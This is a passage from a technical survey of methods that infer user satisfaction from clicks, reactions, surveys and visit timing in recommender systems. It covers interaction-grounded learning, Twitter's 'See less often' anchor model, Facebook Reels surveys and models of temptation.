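Perfect decoding also fails in practice. In their workshop paper, Maghakian and colleagues note that real users occasionally produce every kind of feedback by accident. The ten-image example can tolerate some accidental clicks. If the user always clicks on the image they like and accidentally clicks on each of the others 10% of the time, a click gives the liked image a posterior of about 0.53 and each of the others 0.05. The rule works until the accidental click rate reaches about 44%, above which the liked image's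 posterior falls below 0.2. This tolerance is specific to the example, because the derivation guarantees nothing once decoding is imperfect.

### Why the system needs a dislike button

A posterior above the threshold indicates that the user reacted strongly, but not whether the reaction was good or bad. If one user clicks only on the one image they hate and another clicks only on the one they love, a click raises the image's posterior from 0.1 to 1 in both cases. With two reward states, satisfied and not satisfied, the method counts every strong reaction as satisfaction.

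In logs from a real image service, the researchers found that a two-state version sometimes learned to seek out obviously negative reactions. They explain that people ignore most content, so active annoyance can be as rare as enjoyment. They therefore use three states: 1 for satisfied, 0 for indifferent or inattentive, and −1 for dissatisfied.

To separate 1 from −1, the designers have to supply a "definitely negative" signal, one that dissatisfied users give at least some of the time and satisfied users never give. On an image feed, this could be the dislike button. The method is therefore not wholly free of labels, but it can still learn the meaning of clicks, skips and other signals by itself.

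The three-state method turns each piece of feedback into a number:

- 0 if the posterior of the image is no more than twice its prior
- −1/*α* if the posterior is higher and the user gave the definitely negative signal
- 1 if the posterior is higher and the user did not give that signal

Here *α* is the designers' estimate of how often a dissatisfied user gives the signal. Dividing by *α* compensates for the annoyance that users don't report. Suppose an image always annoys a user, who presses "dislike" 20% of the time and skips it otherwise, and who never skips anything else. With *α* = 0.2, the image's average score is 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so the system learns to avoid it. With *α* = 1, the average is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6, so the system learns to show it. In this example, any *α* above 0.25 gives the annoying image a positive score. The designers can't check *α* directly because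 they don't see unreported dissatisfaction.

In the workshop paper's simulation, the two-state version kept switching between pleasing users and annoying them. The three-state version quickly settled on pleasing them, although dissatisfied users pressed "dislike" only 20% of the time and otherwise skipped. When dislikes were rarer, it learned more slowly but still performed well in the end. Every signal belonged to exactly one reward state, so perfect decoding held by design.

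### Tests on simulated users and a real image service

The first test of the personalised method used Covertype, a dataset for classifying land by its forest cover. For each case, the system received the data and the identity of one of 100 simulated users, then chose a class. The feedback was one of 100 words, with no label showing whether the choice was right. Half of the words were good and half bad, but half of the users reversed their meanings. Maghakian and colleagues found that the model cleanly separated the two groups of users and the two groups of words. The method can therefore learn opposite habits when they are perfectly consistent and the system is given each user's identity.

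The second test simulated readers of Facebook news. It used posts from May to November 2016 by ABC News, CBS News, CNN, Fox News and *The New York Times*, and treated each outlet's readers as one type of user. The three-state method used the angry reaction as its definitely negative signal. The test compared this method with two bandits with fixed rewards, one for emoji reactions and one for comments. Both reflected Facebook's own choices. The company had once counted an emoji reaction as five likes and had later promoted posts that drew comments.

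Of the three methods, only the three-state method consistently showed readers posts they enjoyed. The bandit rewarded for comments increased dissatisfaction among readers of ABC News, Fox News and *The New York Times*. The bandit rewarded for emoji reactions came to favour posts that annoyed readers of CBS News and CNN, who used many of the emojis to express dissatisfaction in the simulation.

The researchers did not know how real readers had felt about the posts, so they estimated satisfaction from the recorded reactions and similarities between the outlets, then generated each reader's feedback from that estimate. The test therefore shows what happens if the groups communicate differently, but it is not independent evidence that they do. The angry reaction is also a doubtful sign that a reader was dissatisfied with a news post, because a reader may be angry about the events in an article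 and still be glad to have read it.

The third test used millions of recorded interactions from an image service with hundreds of millions of users. After each image, a user could click, like, dislike or do nothing. The baseline was the service's existing bandit. Engineers had built its reward by hand from several signals. The table shows the amount of each kind of feedback relative to that baseline, with 95% confidence intervals.

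| Method | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state | 1.067 (0.999 to 1.152) | 1.029 (0.985 to 1.054) | 1.072 (0.751 to 1.274) |
| Two-state | 1.005 (0.926 to 1.091) | 0.949 (0.914 to 0.988) | 1.337 (1.141 to 1.557) |

The two-state version clearly did worse, with about a third more dislikes and 5% fewer likes. The three-state result is less clear. The paper's table caption calls it "equivalent" to the hand-built reward, while the discussion says it "outperforms" that reward. The workshop paper, which has the same figures, says it "directionally improves" on the baseline. All three intervals include 1, so "equivalent" is closer to the evidence, although the interval for dislikes is wide enough to include a fall or rise of a quarter. Matching the baseline is still useful, because the engineers had tuned their reward carefully and, according to the workshop paper, with about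 ten times as much historical data.

Another comparison, using data from different dates, included a bandit trained only to get clicks. The three-state method had ratios of 1.010 for clicks, 1.026 for likes and 0.918 for dislikes, while the click-trained bandit had 0.979, 0.959 and 1.311. Contrary to the caption, these figures can't be relative to the click-trained bandit, because its own ratios would then all be 1. Both methods must have been measured against something else. Dividing one set by the other gives the three-state method about 3% more clicks, 7% more likes and 30% fewer dislikes. Surprisingly, the click-trained bandit got fewer clicks, which Maghakian and colleagues take as support for the three-state model.

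A deeper problem with the results on the logs is that the evaluation treats every click as if it meant the same thing, although the method is based on the idea that clicks mean different things from different people. The workshop paper lists evaluation without known rewards as an open problem and suggests looking at later outcomes with a clearer meaning, such as whether people renew a subscription.

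### Guarantees and longer interactions

The personalised method of 2022 had no guarantee that it would learn efficiently. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, provided the first such guarantee and found a weakness in the threshold. Because the system estimates the posteriors from limited data, a small error near the threshold can change the inferred reward completely. In the example with ten images, a true posterior of 0.21 counts as a strong reaction, but the system would treat it as neutral if it estimated 0.19.

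The solution is a ramp that raises the inferred reward from 0 to 1 as the posterior increases. Its position depends on two bounds that the designers supply, one on the total expected reward of all the images and one on the expected reward of the best image. With one image that always pleases the user and nine that never do, the ramp starts at a posterior of about 0.56 and ends at 1. The inferred reward never exceeds the true one, and with accurate posteriors it equals the true reward for the best image. A policy that maximises the inferred reward therefore finds the best image.

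This is enough for picking one image but not for ranking a feed. Suppose one image pleases the user 90% of the time, another 30% of the time, and the other eight never do. After a satisfied reaction, the first two have posteriors of 0.75 and 0.25. The second posterior is below the start of the ramp, so the method gives that image the same inferred reward as the eight that never please the user.

With a finite set of candidate models, the method's total regret over *T* rounds grows no faster than *T*^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors and terms that depend on the problem's difficulty. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero. The guarantee requires perfect decoding and covers only two reward states.

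In the 2024 experiments, the system named handwritten digits. After a correct answer it received a picture of the next digit, and after a wrong answer it received a picture of the previous digit, so a picture of a 5 could mean success or failure depending on the original image. The better of two algorithms reached 90.3% accuracy with the ramp and 89.4% with the hard threshold, a small difference compared with the standard deviation of about 4 points across the four runs. Zhang and colleagues also had the method choose among five chatbot answers using only a written reply from the user. The method learned to pick better answers, but the same language model had written both the replies and all the good answers.

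*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to interactions with several steps and feedback only at the end. A chatbot, for example, may ask a question before it makes a booking. The regret bound is looser, at *T*^(3/4), because the system also has to learn how to reach the situations in which it can gather feedback. In some situations, every action is equally good or bad. Feedback can't reveal the value of these situations, so the designers have to supply it.

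In a test on about 3,700 restaurant and film booking dialogues, the average reward rose to 0.95 out of 1. The correct actions came from existing datasets, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. The 2026 method again has only two reward states, so it doesn't address the confusion between pleasure and annoyance that led to the three-state version.

### Two people with different habits on one account

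Every version assumes that the system knows the context *x*. On a shared account, *x* identifies the account but not the person using it, who remains hidden. Suppose a parent clicks only on the one image in ten that they like, and a child who clicks on everything uses the account 30% of the time. The child's clicks act like accidental ones. After a click, the posterior probability that the parent likes the image is 1 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 0.27, so the system still detects the parent's preference. If the child used the account half of the time, the posterior would be 0.18 and the system would miss it.

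The problem is worse if two people use the same button for opposite purposes. Suppose the parent's partner, instead of the child, uses the account 30% of the time and clicks only on the one image they dislike, to hide it. After a click, the parent's favourite has a posterior of 0.7 and the partner's disliked image has 0.3, both above 0.2. Unless the partner also presses "dislike", the system counts both people's clicks as satisfaction and ranks the disliked image second, above eight images that nobody minds.

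The independence assumption fails here because the image can reveal who is reacting. Someone on the account who is satisfied with the parent's favourite image is probably the parent, who clicks on images they like. Someone who is satisfied with an image that only the partner likes is the partner, who doesn't click on images they like. The feedback therefore depends on the image even when the reward is the same. Perfect decoding also fails, because a click from this account can mean either satisfaction or dislike.

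A simulation in the 2026 paper resembles this case, except that the system knew whether the feedback was reversed. The feedback matched the reward in 70% of episodes and was reversed in the other 30%. The system's average reward approached 0.7, compared with 0.729 for the best possible policy. At the last step, one action succeeded 90% of the time and each of the other four succeeded 10% of the time. When the system knows that the feedback is not reversed, a positive signal after the best action raises the posterior probability that it is the best from 0.2 to 0.69.

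If the kind of episode were hidden, the same signal would raise the posterior only to 0.33, less than twice the prior, so the rule would treat the reaction as neutral. The same action was best in both kinds of episode, so the simulation covers people who react differently but want the same thing. A parent and child may differ both in how they react and in what they want.

Separate profiles don't help if a parent and child pass a phone back and forth, because a single session on one profile then mixes two ways of clicking. A single user can cause the same problem if they click on pictures for pleasure in the evening but click during the day to check whether pictures are suitable for work.

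## Twitter's use of one explicit signal

Clicks are easier to interpret if the platform also has one reaction whose meaning is clear. On Twitter, now X, users could press "See less often" on a recommended post. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) used that option to estimate how strongly clicks, replies and other behaviour indicate that a user values a post. The image-feed method needed a "definitely negative" signal to separate annoyance from pleasure, whereas this method uses one to help interpret all the other signals.

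Platforms usually combine behaviours using weights that engineers choose, such as a larger one for a reply than for a click. Milli and colleagues argue that it is hard to tell whether these weights match what the designers mean by value, and that the right weights change over time. For instance, when Twitter began to play videos automatically, watching one presumably became weaker evidence of interest.

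Inverse reinforcement learning avoids hand-picked weights but needs a rule for how people make every choice. Milli's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, describes the Twitter method as assuming rational behaviour for only one strong signal. A user may reply out of anger or click out of curiosity, and the method tries to learn from the data how often each happens.

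### The model and its assumptions

The latent variable *V* is 1 if the user values the post and 0 if not. Every behaviour is also a yes-or-no variable, including the anchor *A*, which is 1 if the user presses the button. A Bayesian network is a diagram that connects these variables with arrows. Each arrow runs from a "parent" variable to one whose probability it directly affects. An arrow runs from *V* to clicking because people click more on posts they value, and another runs from clicking to replying because a user has to open a post before replying.

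The system then scores each post by P(*V* = 1 | all behaviours), the posterior probability that the user values it. To make this possible, the designers state what the anchor implies. For a negative signal they set P(*V* = 1 | *A* = 1) close to 0, and for a positive one close to 1. The identification argument has four steps:

1. Take all the posts that drew the same set of behaviours. Let *v* be the unknown share that users valued, *a*₁ the rate at which people press the button on valued posts, and *a*₀ the rate on unvalued ones. The observed press rate is *p* = *a*₁*v* + *a*₀(1 − *v*).
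2. Solve for the unknown share: *v* = (*a*₀ − *p*) / (*a*₀ − *a*₁). This works only if *a*₀ and *a*₁ differ, so the first assumption is that value always affects the press rate.
3. Assume that no other behaviour depends on the press, which is usually the last thing a user does with a post. The two rates then depend only on the anchor's own parents, such as whether the user clicked first.
4. Assume that a press means the same thing whatever the values of those parents. The stated meaning of the anchor then divides the presses between valued and unvalued posts, and dividing by the number of posts of each kind gives *a*₁ and *a*₀.

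Step 4 also needs the overall share of valued posts and how common the anchor's parents are among valued and unvalued posts. For Twitter, Milli and colleagues assumed that nobody presses "See less often" on something they value. In that case *a*₁ is 0, the assumption in step 4 holds automatically, and the formula simplifies to *v* = 1 − *p*/*a*₀.

### What watching a video means

Suppose a platform sends 10,000 notifications about posts with videos, and users value half of them. Users press the button 200 times, always on notifications they don't value, so *a*₀ is 200/5,000, or 4%. They watch the video in 1,000 cases and press the button in 20 of those, a rate of 2%. The probability that a user who watched the video valued the notification is then 1 − 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. This equals the share of all notifications that users value, so watching seems to carry no information about value.

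The same formula gives a negative probability for clicks. Users click on 2,500 notifications and press the button on 125 of those (5%), so the probability of value comes out as 1 − 0.05/0.04 = −0.25. The formula fails because people often click to find out what a post is before they dismiss it, so clicking itself raises the press rate.

The remedy is to draw an arrow from clicking to the button and calculate *a*₀ for clicked notifications only. This calculation requires knowing how many unvalued notifications people clicked on. Milli and colleagues estimate that number by comparing notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones that its algorithm chose. Suppose people click on 10% of the random notifications and 25% of the chosen ones. If they value none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones, they must click on 10% of the notifications they don't value and 40% of those they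 do.

Therefore, 500 of the 5,000 unvalued notifications got a click. All 125 presses came from these, so *a*₀ is 125/500, or 25%. Watching the video now gives 1 − 0.02/0.25 = 0.92, which is strong evidence of value.

A click gives 0.80 because the comparison with random notifications implies that 2,000 of the 2,500 clicks were on valued posts. The figure would be the same whether people had pressed the button 50 times or 200. It does depend on the guess that nobody values a random notification. If users valued one in ten, a click would give about 0.88, and if they valued one in five, it would give 1. Milli and colleagues call the comparison a heuristic and caution that an algorithm built to get clicks may raise the click rate without raising value.

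### Notifications on Twitter

The application covered notifications that Twitter's algorithms generated, such as a message that several accounts had just liked somebody's post. Most users got fewer than one such notification a day. A user could open a notification from the phone's home screen or click on it in a tab inside the app, but only the tab offered "See less often". Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of interactions by millions of users.

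In their graph, value affects every behaviour except looking at the tab, which people may do to see other notifications. Clicking and opening lead to later actions, such as replying or watching a video. Looking at the tab, clicking and opening all directly affect use of the button. The researchers set the overall share of valued notifications at one half, and assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones.

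The researchers compared this graph with two simpler ones. One treated all behaviours as independent once it is known whether the user valued the post, and the other left out the arrows from clicking and opening to the button. The table gives the inferred probability that a user valued the post after each behaviour. It includes the impossible negative values, which they replaced with 0 in their main results.

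| Behaviour | Independent behaviours | No arrows from click or open to button | Full graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out of notifications | −99.74 | −0.932 | −0.072 |
| Clicking in the tab | −1.194 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opening from the home screen | −0.366 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Staying active in the app | −1.092 | 0.157 | 0.719 |
| Watching the video | −0.475 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Looking for over 6 seconds | −0.525 | 0.264 | 0.802 |
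| Following a link | −0.302 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Looking for over 12 seconds | −0.254 | 0.245 | 0.948 |
| Marking as a favourite | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweeting | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Looking for over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Quoting in a new post | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The independent model fails in the way the worked example showed. Its value of −1.194 for clicks implies that people pressed the button about 4.4 times as often after a click as overall. With the two arrows added, every behaviour except opting out counts in a post's favour.

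The full graph also captures combinations that a fixed weight per behaviour would miss. Staying active in the app raises the probability of value to 0.906 if the user came in through the notification, but it is only 0.641 if they clicked in the tab. A user who clicks in the tab was already using the app, so their activity may have nothing to do with the notification.

The overall level of these scores depends on the assumption that users valued half of the notifications, so the scores don't estimate how many posts people valued. Milli and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a different share would mostly rescale the scores. Some of the ordering is also debatable. Looking at a post for 20 seconds ranks above retweeting it, even though reading time is an ambiguous signal.

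Milli and colleagues reported no engagement figures because engagement can't be used to judge a measure of value that differs from it. Instead, they checked whether the results matched their expectations, for example that a favourite should count for more than a click. This is a weak test, since they had added the two arrows after the graph without them gave implausible results. They list stronger tests, such as asking people why they pressed a button, comparing the scores with survey answers, and checking whether more users complain or leave once the platform ranks by the new measure. The paper reports no results from these tests.

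### Weaknesses of the button as an anchor

Whether people use the anchor as intended matters less than one might expect. Milli and colleagues rejected favourites as an anchor because people also use them to bookmark a post or end a conversation. Someone might likewise press "See less often" on a post they value because they are getting too many notifications. But if a tenth of the presses in the worked example came from valued posts, the figure for watching the video would rise only from 0.92 to 0.94.

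A bigger problem is that people rarely press the button. With 100 video views instead of 1,000, the expected number of presses would be two. More than a quarter of the time, there would by chance be either none, which gives an estimate of 1.0, or at least four, which gives at most 0.84. Quoting a post scores exactly 1.0 in all three of Twitter's models, which is what the formula gives if nobody pressed the button on a post they had quoted. Since both actions are rare, that score is weak evidence that people value everything they quote, and some people quote posts to mock them.

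Many users never press such buttons. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that usage of controls is often low and that some people use them far more than others. This can bias the model's estimate if the people who never press the button behave differently from everyone else. Suppose they account for half of the clicks on unvalued posts and three-quarters of the views of unvalued videos. The press rate after watching is then low partly because so many of the viewers never press the button, and the model gives 0.92 when the true figure is 0.84.

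The model also interprets signals the same way for every user, unlike the personalised method for the image feed. Hidden context causes a further error, because the measure of value depends only on the user and the item. Milli explains this in a footnote to the thesis with the example of a dress that the user has just bought, still likes and doesn't need to see again. Similarly, a parent who dismisses a thriller because a child has come in is reporting accurately on that evening. If a streaming service ignored the context and stopped showing thrillers, the viewer in the running example would lose 0.40 on every evening alone, even if the service could tell that the child was in bed.

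The child's presence can also distort what the system learns about other behaviour. Suppose the parent dismisses 50% of unsuitable titles when the child is there but only 5% when alone, because a bad suggestion then does little harm. If 30% of unsuitable titles appear on evenings with the child, the average press rate for unsuitable titles is 18.5%. Suppose also that the parent plays cartoon previews only with the child and thriller previews only when alone, and that 80% of the titles previewed in each case suit the occasion. The press rate is 10% after a cartoon preview and 1% after a thriller preview. The formula gives 0.46 for the cartoon preview and 0.95 for the thriller preview, though both should be 0.80.

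This is the same mistake as leaving out the arrow from clicking to the button. Twitter could add that arrow because it recorded every click, but a streaming service has no record of the child.

Platforms still add such controls. An update to Reels, Facebook's short videos, included a "Not Interested" button, according to Tubefilter (2025). But a platform can also ask a random sample of users a question instead of waiting for them to press a button.

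### Survey answers on Facebook Reels

Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items. Because the platform chooses when to ask, the answers don't come only from people who seek out a control. The usual approach is also simpler than Twitter's. The platform trains a model to predict the survey answers from behaviour. This requires labels, which the answers provide, but it needs neither a graph nor a guess about the share of valued posts.

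Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system of this kind. Each day, Facebook randomly picks some viewing sessions and asks the user one question about a video they have just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta reduces the answers to two classes. It gets thousands of answers a day, which is very few for a platform of that size.

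Meta trains a small model on top of its main ranking model to predict the probability that a user is satisfied with a video. The small model takes as input the main model's predictions of many kinds of behaviour for that user and video, along with some extra features. The final ranking modestly boosts videos with a high probability of satisfaction and demotes those with a low one. Meta also uses the satisfaction predictions earlier, when it selects candidates for ranking.

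Meta compared the model with its previous rule for guessing interests from behaviour, using survey answers as the standard.

| | Previous rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Precision is the share of videos classified as matching a user's interests that did match them, and recall is the share of matching videos that the method found. According to users' answers, more than half of the matches under the old rule were wrong, and over a third are still wrong under the new model. Some of this error may be noise in the answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated at only about 0.2 with people's answers.

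In live tests with more than 10 million users, Meta found 5.4% more high survey ratings, 6.84% fewer low ones and 5.2% more total engagement. Violations of its content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta reported these figures itself, without margins of error. The model is designed to improve outcomes like these ratings, so the gains show that it met Meta's target but not that Meta chose the right one.

A survey question defines value much as the choice of anchor does, and different questions give different results. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), who all worked at Meta, tested three questions on a large video feed in 18 countries. One was the question about interests, which received 58,872 answers. The others were whether the video was worth the user's time and how likely the user was to return for more posts like it.

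Without survey answers, a model predicted with 78.0% accuracy whether users would return the next day. Adding an answer about returning raised accuracy to 83.0%, while adding the answer about interests raised it only to 78.2%, which was not a significant change. This is consistent with the better retention that Meta reports from its interest model, since better matching may keep people on the platform over time even if a single answer predicts little about the next day. The higher accuracy also doesn't make the question about returning a better measure of value to the user, because people may expect to return to something that tempts them but that they would rather give up.

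### Who declines to answer

Meta weights survey answers to correct for people who don't respond, but it doesn't give the response rate or describe who declines. It lists bias in survey sampling and delivery as an unsolved problem. Bakhshi and colleagues estimated each person's probability of answering from age, region, activity and time on the platform, then weighted the answers so that respondents resembled the whole group on those characteristics. They don't report which groups answered least.

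The clearest evidence about non-response is an older study from Google. In 2020, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues reported in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* that users of a large recommender answered about 2% of its surveys, and that the response rate rose with satisfaction. For example, suppose half of all users are satisfied, and that satisfied users answer 3% of the time and dissatisfied users 1%. Then 75% of the answers will come from satisfied users.

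To correct this, they weighted each answer by one divided by the estimated probability of getting it. With the right probabilities, this restores the true half. In their tests, the weighted model made smaller errors for people who rarely respond, and ranking with it reduced dissatisfying experiences in live use. *USM* (2024) also models who submits a survey, and reports that the rates at which users flagged sexual or inappropriate content fell by 1.44% to 3.9%.

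Weighting can correct only for differences that the platform records. If two users look identical in the data but one is annoyed and closes the survey, the weights can't make up for the missing answer. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that non-response bias remains even in randomised experiments when answering is optional. Some of Meta's 5.4% rise in high ratings could therefore come from a change in who answered, if its weights don't fully capture that change.

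A parent with a child on their lap is probably less likely to answer than the same parent alone. The answers from that account would then come mostly from evenings when the parent is alone, and weights based on age, region or activity would not correct the imbalance. Time of day and device, which the Google model also used, might partly correct it.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of a user's true satisfaction. When people share a screen, it isn't clear whose satisfaction the answers reflect. If Facebook asks how well a cartoon matches "your interests", a parent may truthfully answer "not at all", even if the cartoon was the best choice for the two people watching.

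## A user torn between impulse and considered preference

A survey answer can be hard to interpret even when one person watches alone. Somebody who scrolls for an hour may enjoy most of the videos and still wish they had stopped after ten minutes. These two goals belong to one person and compete within a single session, so asking who is watching doesn't separate them as it can for a parent and child who share a television. The Twitter model can't represent this conflict because it gives each post a single hidden value.

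Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self. They assumed that the platform wants its users to be happy but sees only how long they stay. They compared the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may hope the host will take the bowl away.

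### Two selves in one session

In the model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, as long as that self is still interested.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.
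- *W* is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time an item takes.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, the user leaves at the first item that doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W* and brings the reflective self nothing. Therefore

expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

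expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and doesn't open it if the expected net value is negative. The table shows five feeds with *W* = 1.

| Feed | *v* | *q* | *p* | Expected items | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More lasting interest | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
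| More moreish | 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Padded | 1.2 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Too moreish | 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the average session from five items to eight, but one raises the user's net value to 8 and the other lowers it to 2. A platform that sees only the average length can't tell them apart. The padded feed has the same fault, even though impulse plays no part in it. An example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available, it is either more moreish or holds the user's interest longer at a lower value per item.

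In the last feed, the user quits. If the platform starts from the first feed and gradually raises *p*, sessions lengthen until they reach ten items at a *p* of about 0.83, where the net value is zero. Beyond that point the user stops coming and engagement collapses. With many users, the platform might get some warning, because users with better alternatives would leave first, and visits would fall while sessions got longer.

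Moreish content can also be good for the user. Suppose an item's value rises with its moreishness, as *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*, and *q* stays at 0.80. The net value then peaks at 6 when *p* is 0.5, compared with 5 when *p* is zero. But a platform that maximised session length would raise *p* to about 0.90, where sessions average 13.6 items and the user's net value falls to zero.

A platform could find out which kind of feed it has by asking users how worthwhile a session was and comparing their answers with the session's length. If ratings fall for the longest sessions, impulse probably outlasts interest, since whichever lasts longer is usually what makes a session exceptionally long. The platform could also insert breaks, which give the reflective self a chance to leave. If many people leave at a break, the feed is probably moreish. If automatic play increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more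 than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

These inferences depend on the designer's assumptions about how breaks and automatic play affect users. A user who was enjoying the feed may leave at a break because the interruption annoyed them. Turning automatic play off doesn't remove impulse, because the user then chooses from a row of previews. If each preview has a 10% chance of triggering an impulsive choice, a row of ten has about a 65% chance of triggering at least one.

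Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit the model to real users. The model assumes that people correctly predict how much they will gain from a visit, and that using the platform doesn't change their tastes or create habits.

### What a tempted person would want on the menu

A platform records far more than session length, so it might seem that a complete record of what people choose would reveal their considered preferences. Milli proves in her thesis that it would not. The proof uses a model of temptation that the economists Gul and Pesendorfer published in 2001. A person first chooses a menu, at a time when nothing is tempting them, and later picks an item from it. Each item *x* has a commitment utility *c(x)*, which is its worth to the person when nothing else is on offer, and a temptation utility *t(x)*. When the time comes, the person picks the item with the highest *c(x)* + *t(x)*. The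 worth of a menu beforehand is

(highest *c* + *t* on the menu) − (highest *t* on the menu).

A menu with one item is worth that item's commitment utility, *c*. On a longer menu, resisting temptation takes effort, which lowers the menu's value. Suppose a documentary has a commitment utility of 5 and a temptation utility of 0, while a stream of short clips has a commitment utility of 2 and a temptation utility of 2. Offered both, the viewer picks the documentary because its utilities add up to 5 and those of the clips add up to 4. But the menu is worth only 5 − 2 = 3, because watching the documentary is less enjoyable when the clips are also available.

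If the clips' temptation utility is 4 instead, the viewer gives in and picks them, because their total is 6 and the documentary's is 5. A second viewer feels no temptation and likes the clips better, with commitment utilities of 6 for the clips and 5 for the documentary. The two viewers make the same choice from every menu but prefer different menus.

| | Tempted viewer | Untempted viewer |
|---|---|---|
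| Choice when both are available | Clips | Clips |
| Worth of a menu with only the documentary | 5 | 5 |
| Worth of a menu with only the clips | 2 | 6 |
| Worth of a menu with both | 2 | 6 |

The general proof works the same way. Choices from a menu depend only on the sum *c* + *t*. For any person, we can invent another whose commitment utilities rank the items in the opposite order, then set the second person's temptation utilities so that every sum stays the same. Both people make identical choices from every menu, so no algorithm can distinguish them from those choices. The formula printed in the thesis keeps the original order, but changing a sign repairs the proof. More data wouldn't help, and neither would noisy choices if their frequencies depended only on the sums.

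Menu comparisons can distinguish the two viewers because people make them before temptation sets in. When the choice is between having only the documentary and having both options, the tempted viewer chooses the documentary alone, by 5 to 2, and the untempted viewer chooses both, by 6 to 5. Milli shows that, for any two items, comparing each item alone with the pair reveals which one the person would pick and which is more tempting.

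Even 20 titles make more than a million possible menus, too many to compare them all. But a menu's value depends on only two of its items, the one the person would pick and the most tempting one, so 20 titles give at most 210 distinct cases. Milli's algorithm first ranks the items twice, by which the person would pick and by how tempting they are, and then sorts these cases. The number of questions grows with *n*² log *n* for *n* items, or with *n* log *n* if an approximate ranking of the menus is enough.

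Milli gives theory and simulations but no tests on people. The method needs people who can foresee their own temptation, and a platform would have to ask them at a calm moment. Milli does cite older studies in which people restricted their own options to eat better, save money, avoid procrastination or smoke less, so some people do want to commit themselves in advance. On a platform, blocking a provocative account or setting a time limit could serve as a menu comparison without anyone having to be asked. But in the model, somebody who isn't tempted gains nothing from removing an option, so a system that applied it literally would treat a block as a sign of temptation even when the person only wanted to avoid scrolling past dull posts.

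### Whether people come back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look for users' considered preferences in the timing of their visits rather than in the choices they make during them. They reason that a session that appeals to impulse may bring a user back soon afterwards, while a valuable one keeps the chance of a return higher for longer.

They describe visits with a Hawkes process, a model of events in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. At time *t*, the user's rate of visits is

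*λ(t)* = *μ* + sum over past visits at times *s* of [*α*₁*β*₁e^(−*β*₁(*t* − *s*)) + *α*₂*β*₂e^(−*β*₂(*t* − *s*))].

Here *μ* is a constant base rate, and *α*₁ and *α*₂ are the expected numbers of extra visits a session directly triggers through impulse and through value. They depend on how well the session's content matches two lists of numbers for the user, one for what the user finds moreish and one for what they find valuable. *β*₁ and *β*₂ determine how fast each effect fades, and the impulsive effect is assumed to fade faster.

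In most of the experiments, *β*₁ is 4 and *β*₂ is 1. Suppose these are rates per day, and that a session triggers as many extra visits through impulse as through value. Half of the impulse-driven visits then come within about 4 hours, and half of the value-driven visits within about 17 hours. Right after the session, impulse adds four times as much to the visit rate as value does. A day later, impulse accounts for about a sixth of the session's effect on the visit rate, and after two days for about 1%.

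Agarwal and colleagues prove that the timing of visits identifies both lists, along with the base rate and the two rates of decay. If the content stays the same, a session's effect is the sum of two exponential curves, and only one pair of curves with different decay rates can produce a given sum. Variation in the content then shows how the size of each curve depends on what the user saw. The proof needs several conditions:

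- The two effects fade at different rates.
- The platform already knows the features of every item and the formula that turns a match into extra visits.
- The sessions vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature, but there is also some period in which the user would see the same items whenever they arrived.
- The content of a session does not depend on when the user visited before.

The last condition is hard to meet. A platform violates it by saving its most tempting videos for people who have stayed away for a week, and any recommender that updates after each visit may violate it too.

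The experiments used visits simulated by the model itself, with 1,000 items and ten features. The estimates became more accurate with more data and with a larger gap between the two decay rates. When the rates were equal, the method couldn't separate moreishness from value. Ranking items by the estimated value list gave the simulated user the highest value possible. Agarwal and colleagues' model doesn't include engagement, so they used ranking by both lists together as a stand-in. This ranking gave the user almost half as much value once the two lists conflicted even slightly.

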